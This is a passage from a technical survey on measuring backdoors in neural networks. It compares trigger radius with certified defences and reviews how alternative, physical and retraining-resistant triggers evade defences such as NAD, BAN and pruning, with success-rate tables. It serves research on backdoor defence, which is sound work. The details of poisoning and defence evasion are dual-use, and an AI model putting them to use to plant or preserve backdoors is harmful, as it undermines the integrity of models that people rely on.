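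Evans and Tanner call the lower threshold provable under their assumptions, but they estimated L from the slope at the network's current weights. Like CLEVER's sampled slopes, this can miss a steeper slope nearby. The figure of 0.0032 is therefore only an estimate, and it covers only one image. For Phi-2, a language model, they describe a related estimate as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

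A large value of this radius can be good or bad, depending on the prediction. On a clean image, it means that compression won't easily cause an error. On a triggered image that the network already labels "truck", it means that only a large change to the weights can remove the backdoor's effect. For triggered images, this radius is a closer measure of the backdoor's persistence under fine-tuning than the trigger radius is.

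### Comparing the guarantees

A large trigger radius means that the backdoor is robust, whereas a large defensive certificate means that an attacker has to do more to succeed or to escape detection. The two numbers aren't comparable even when both are L2 distances. A trigger radius of 0.5 refers to changes to one triggered image, while a RAB radius of 0.5 limits the combined size of patterns spread over the whole training set.

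| Measure | Held fixed | May vary | Kind of result | A large value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger radius, as published | Backdoored network, pixels outside the trigger | Pixels inside the trigger region | Upper bound from a search, not a certificate | A tenacious backdoor |
| RAB | Triggered test image, training labels | Patterns on training images | Proof with 99.9% confidence | Bolder or more numerous patterns can't alter the prediction |
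| PECAN | Limit on changes to the test image | Training examples, test image within the limit | Proof without sampling | More poisoned examples can't alter the prediction |
| (R, ρ)-robustness | Randomised training and prediction procedure | R training examples and a test change of size ρ | Proof using sampled probabilities | A larger combined attack can't alter the prediction |
| CBD | Detector and its alarm threshold | Trigger, target label and network | Proof for triggers with a given noise tolerance | Detection is certain for larger triggers |
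| Pham and Sun | Network, patch size, required success rate | Patch position and pixel values | Proofs on samples plus a statistical test | No patch of a larger size works that often |
| Evans and Tanner | Input image | Weights | Lower bound, certified only if L is | The prediction survives larger changes to the weights |

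## What can the radius around one known trigger not show?

The trigger radius covers only the area around one pattern, so it can't reveal other patterns that activate the same backdoor. It is also a poor predictor of how the backdoor behaves when someone moves, rotates or prints the trigger, or retrains the network. Measuring the radius requires a known trigger.

### Measuring from a recovered pattern

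Definition 1 starts from the mask M and the pattern Δ. The attacker knows both, but a defender usually has only a pattern recovered by trigger inversion. The defender can still search from that pattern, but this gives the radius around the recovered pattern, which may differ from the radius around the planted one.

In the earlier linear classifier, a white trigger pixel replaces a grey one whose values are all 0.4. This raises the margin of "truck" from −1.5 to 1.5 and gives an L2 radius of 0.5. Suppose inversion returns the same white pixel with a mask value of 0.6. Each colour then rises by only 0.36, the margin reaches 0.3, and the radius is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The recovered trigger still works, but measuring around it makes the backdoor look five times as fragile. Such underestimates seem likely in practice, because methods such as Neural Cleanse penalise large masks, which favours triggers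 that only just work.

The recovered pattern may also be in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between recovered and planted masks by dividing the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. For example, a copy of the white square that is one pixel out of place shares six of the twelve pixels covered by the two squares, an overlap of 50%. The overlap was about 10% to 60% for ordinary backdoors and below 20% for backdoors trained to have a smaller radius.

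A recovered pattern can still be a good substitute for the planted trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested this by retraining networks to give correct labels when the recovered pattern was present, then trying the planted trigger. With patterns from TABOR, another inversion method, retraining changed the planted trigger's success rate by 97.5 percentage points for an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.5 points for the version with a smaller radius. The pattern recovered from the ordinary backdoor evidently relied on much the same mechanism as the planted trigger. The one recovered from the smaller-radius version probably didn't, so a radius measured around it would not be evidence about the planted trigger. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, also warn that a recovered trigger may not be the true one.

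### Why a local measure misses other patterns

Suppose a trigger is a single grey value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The attacker planted the value 1, and the network classifies the image as "truck" for every value above 0.8, so the radius is 0.2. If the network also outputs "truck" for every value below 0.3, black works as well as white, but the radius is still 0.2. The largest change that still produces "truck" would be 1, which suggests the second range. But both measures hold every pixel outside the trigger region fixed, so neither can detect a pattern elsewhere in the image.

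In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) backdoored classifiers of ImageNet photographs and then constructed new patches that activated the backdoor, without using the planted trigger. In a five-class network with a BadNets backdoor, the planted trigger succeeded on 72.6% of test images and the best new patch on 89.2%. So on at least 16.6% of the test images, the new patch worked and the planted trigger failed. If failures count as zero, the trigger radius on those images is zero, even though another patch activates the backdoor.

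These patches depended on the backdoor. In a small user study, five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning built patches for networks from the TrojAI programme, and these succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones. Many of the patches that Sun and colleagues made shared colours with the planted trigger, so some may be loose variants of it. But when Sun and colleagues planted a black and white trigger, two noisy patches that looked completely different from it succeeded on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself. The ImageNet networks had learned their triggers at random positions, which may have made them respond to a wider range of patterns.

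### The backdoor region

Abad and colleagues explain such patterns by dividing the network into two parts. The first turns an image into a list of features, 512 numbers in their experiments, and the second turns the features into scores. In their account, poisoned training makes the first part map triggered images to a "backdoor region" of feature space, and the second part gives the target label to anything in that region. Many different images can have similar features, so many different changes to an image can move its features into this region. Abad and colleagues call such a change an alternative trigger.

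They planted BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They then tried three defences. BAN and NAD retrain the network using clean data, while "unlearning" retrains it on triggered images with their correct labels.

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. The detailed results for BAN and NAD are lower, but still far above chance (10% on CIFAR-10). The table gives success rates for ResNet-18.

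| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The 90% figure may come from the unlearning tests. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective after unlearning, which also didn't fully remove the Input-Aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image.

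In all these repaired networks, the original trigger fails on most images. If failures count as a radius of zero, the trigger's mean radius would be small, and a defender might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### Alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial examples?

It is less clear that these patterns exploit a surviving backdoor. Abad and colleagues made a separate pattern for each image and each network, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, which can also fool clean networks. They confirmed that the planted triggers had no effect on clean networks but don't report searching those networks for alternative triggers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a success rate such as 80.9% depends on the backdoor.

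The permitted changes were also fairly large. In the main tests, each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, that allows an L2 size of about 7.0, compared with 4.2 for the white square. Even at a quarter of the pixel limit, a standard adversarial attack on the BadNets network produced the target label for 98.2% of images. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show that an attack used the backdoor.

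Their main evidence is a "backdoor direction", the difference between the average features of images with the trigger and those of the same images without it. Moving the features of 100 clean images in this direction raised the average probability of the target label, "truck", from about 7% to nearly 100%. Alternative triggers also moved features in this direction, more so than the standard attack did, but the search for them favoured patterns that did this, so some agreement was expected. The features of real trucks may also lie in this direction. Comparing it with the direction from other images to real trucks would help to show whether it is specific to the backdoor.

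The definition of the backdoor region has a similar problem. Abad and colleagues first describe it as part of the set of features that receive the target label, but later equate it with the whole set. If the target label is "truck", the broader definition includes photographs of real trucks and every adversarial example that the network labels "truck", so clean networks would have a backdoor region too. Abad and colleagues promise in the abstract to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but their argument is an interpretation that depends on assumptions about how triggers shift features.

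They also ran an attack that could produce any wrong label, and the backdoor's target label was among the least common results. In one WaNet network it came up only about 1% of the time. For small changes spread over the whole image, a clean image is therefore usually closer to other labels than to the target label. The clean radius extends only to the nearest boundary, so it wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

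A single pattern that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, as Abad and colleagues say, but they leave finding one to future work. The patches from 2020 are closer to this, because each worked on many images and they had little effect on clean networks. There is therefore good evidence that backdoored networks respond to patterns nobody planted. It is plausible but not yet established that such patterns keep working after defences are applied because they exploit the original backdoor.

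### A patch of a different size in a different place

A pattern can also reveal a backdoor's target label even if it differs from the trigger in size and position. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. The planted trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the bottom right-hand corner, with "mushroom" as its target label. They placed a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre of each of 256 images and optimised it to change the image's features as much as possible, without aiming at any label.

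Of 1,000 classes, "mushroom" gained the most probability on average. Its average rose by only 3.43 percentage points, from near zero, so the model can have given "mushroom" a probability above 50% on at most about 7% of the images. The patch was enough to identify the target, but it seldom had the full effect of a trigger.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a second model with the same target but a trigger spread faintly over the whole image. There the central patch left "mushroom" in 218th place, so not just any patch can easily produce this label. A small change spread over the whole image put the label first and raised its probability by 30.61 points. In these two models, the patterns that exposed the backdoor were local when the planted trigger was local, and spread out when the trigger was spread out. Measuring the radius around the corner trigger couldn't have revealed the central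 patch, because that measurement allows no changes to the centre of the image.

### Moving, turning and printing a trigger

A norm can give a small shift of the trigger a large size, and can give short and long moves the same size. Moving the white square by one pixel barely changes how the image looks, but in the earlier example the move had an L2 size of about 3.4, the same as darkening the whole square from white to 0.35. Over the same background, moving it by two pixels has a size of 4.8. Moving it by three pixels or by twenty has a size of 5.9, because the distance stops growing once the old and new squares no longer overlap. In the L∞ norm, all of these moves have a size of 0.8.

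Li, Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of such moves in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), using CIFAR-10 networks with a three-by-three trigger. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. They also mirrored whole images, or shrank them slightly and padded them with black. The table gives success rates on a VGG-19 network for BadNets and for the Consistent Attack, which has a symmetrical trigger.

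| Change to the image | BadNets | Consistent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 95.7% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 22.7% | 67.1% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.6% | 3.7% |

Mirroring a photograph changes most of its pixels, so it is a large change in the L2 norm. But it lowered the BadNets network's clean accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.0% and had no real effect on the symmetrical trigger. Knowing the L2 size of these changes wouldn't have helped predict these results.

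Tolerance to movement could have its own radius, defined as the shortest move in pixels that makes the trigger fail. A three-by-three square fits into a 32-by-32 image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, so a program can test them all. The answer for whole-pixel moves would be exact, unlike the result of a gradient search. Rotation and scaling are continuous, but each involves only one number, so testing closely spaced values should come near the true limit.

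Position can matter even more in object detection, where a network has to find and label every object in a scene. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with a trigger in the top left-hand corner and tested it at 144 positions across the image. The average success rate was about 4%. Within a small area around that corner, the average ranged from 12.8% for the smallest trigger to 51.3% for the largest. In a separate test, resizing the trigger also lowered its success rate.

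Printing and photographing a trigger changes its position, angle, size and colours at once. When Li and colleagues printed a few triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from different distances, the ordinary BadNets backdoor failed. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes testing models that match images with text, using printed stickers as triggers. BadNets became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or the target object was off-centre, but the comparison uses example images and reports no success rates.

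Physical triggers can also be reliable. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. Six of the seven objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, triggered the backdoor in a VGG-16 face recognition network on at least 98% of photographs. Earrings worked on only 69%, apparently because the network made little use of the edge of the face. Networks trained with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas as triggers also responded to real ones.

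No two photographs of a person in sunglasses have the same pixels, so these triggers worked despite changes that would be very large in any norm. The training photographs already varied in setting, and Wenger and colleagues also applied the usual flips, shifts and rotations. The networks therefore had to learn the object itself, whereas an identical square in a fixed position lets a network rely on exact pixels. Making the triggers work also required poisoning a large share of the training data, about 15% to 25%.

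### Surviving retraining

Measuring the trigger radius involves changing the image while keeping the network's weights fixed. Retraining changes the weights, but the attacker can keep using the same trigger. A backdoor can therefore fail after a small change to the image yet survive retraining, or the reverse.

Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU unit that responds to the white square and outputs zero on every clean image. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change the unit's weights, because the unit doesn't affect the errors on those images, so the backdoor may survive. But pruning units that output zero on clean images removes the backdoor completely. Both results are the same whether the unit stops responding when the square's brightness falls to 0.5 or to 0.95, although the L∞ radius is ten times as large in the first case.

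How well a real backdoor survives also depends heavily on the defence. Xu and Koffas tested twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and the table shows how often three of them succeeded after defences were applied. Before any defence, all three succeeded more than 99% of the time. Fine-pruning and ANP remove units, while the other methods retrain the network.

| Backdoor | Plain fine-tuning | I-BAU | FST | Fine-pruning | ANP |
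|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 44.0% | 76.0% | 13.1% | 71.7% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 8.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

BadNets survives I-BAU much better than Blend does, but Blend survives FST much better than BadNets does. The radius ranks the two backdoors in only one order, so it can't predict both results.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing ordinary backdoors with versions trained to have a smaller radius. For DEFEAT, the attack with a nearly invisible trigger, they applied fine-pruning and NAD on three datasets. The ordinary backdoor kept success rates of 79.2% to 87.6%, and the version with the smaller radius kept 79.6% to 88.0%. In each of the six comparisons, the two versions differed by less than two percentage points.

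For these two defences, the comparison covers only one attack, which Zhu and colleagues chose because earlier work had found that it resisted both. They also limited each defence to a five-point loss of clean accuracy, which may have kept it from removing more of the backdoor. NAD left DEFEAT with a success rate of about 80% in these tests, but Abad and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of BadNets to 8.9%. The choice of attack and the defence's settings can evidently affect a backdoor's survival far more than the reduction in radius did here.
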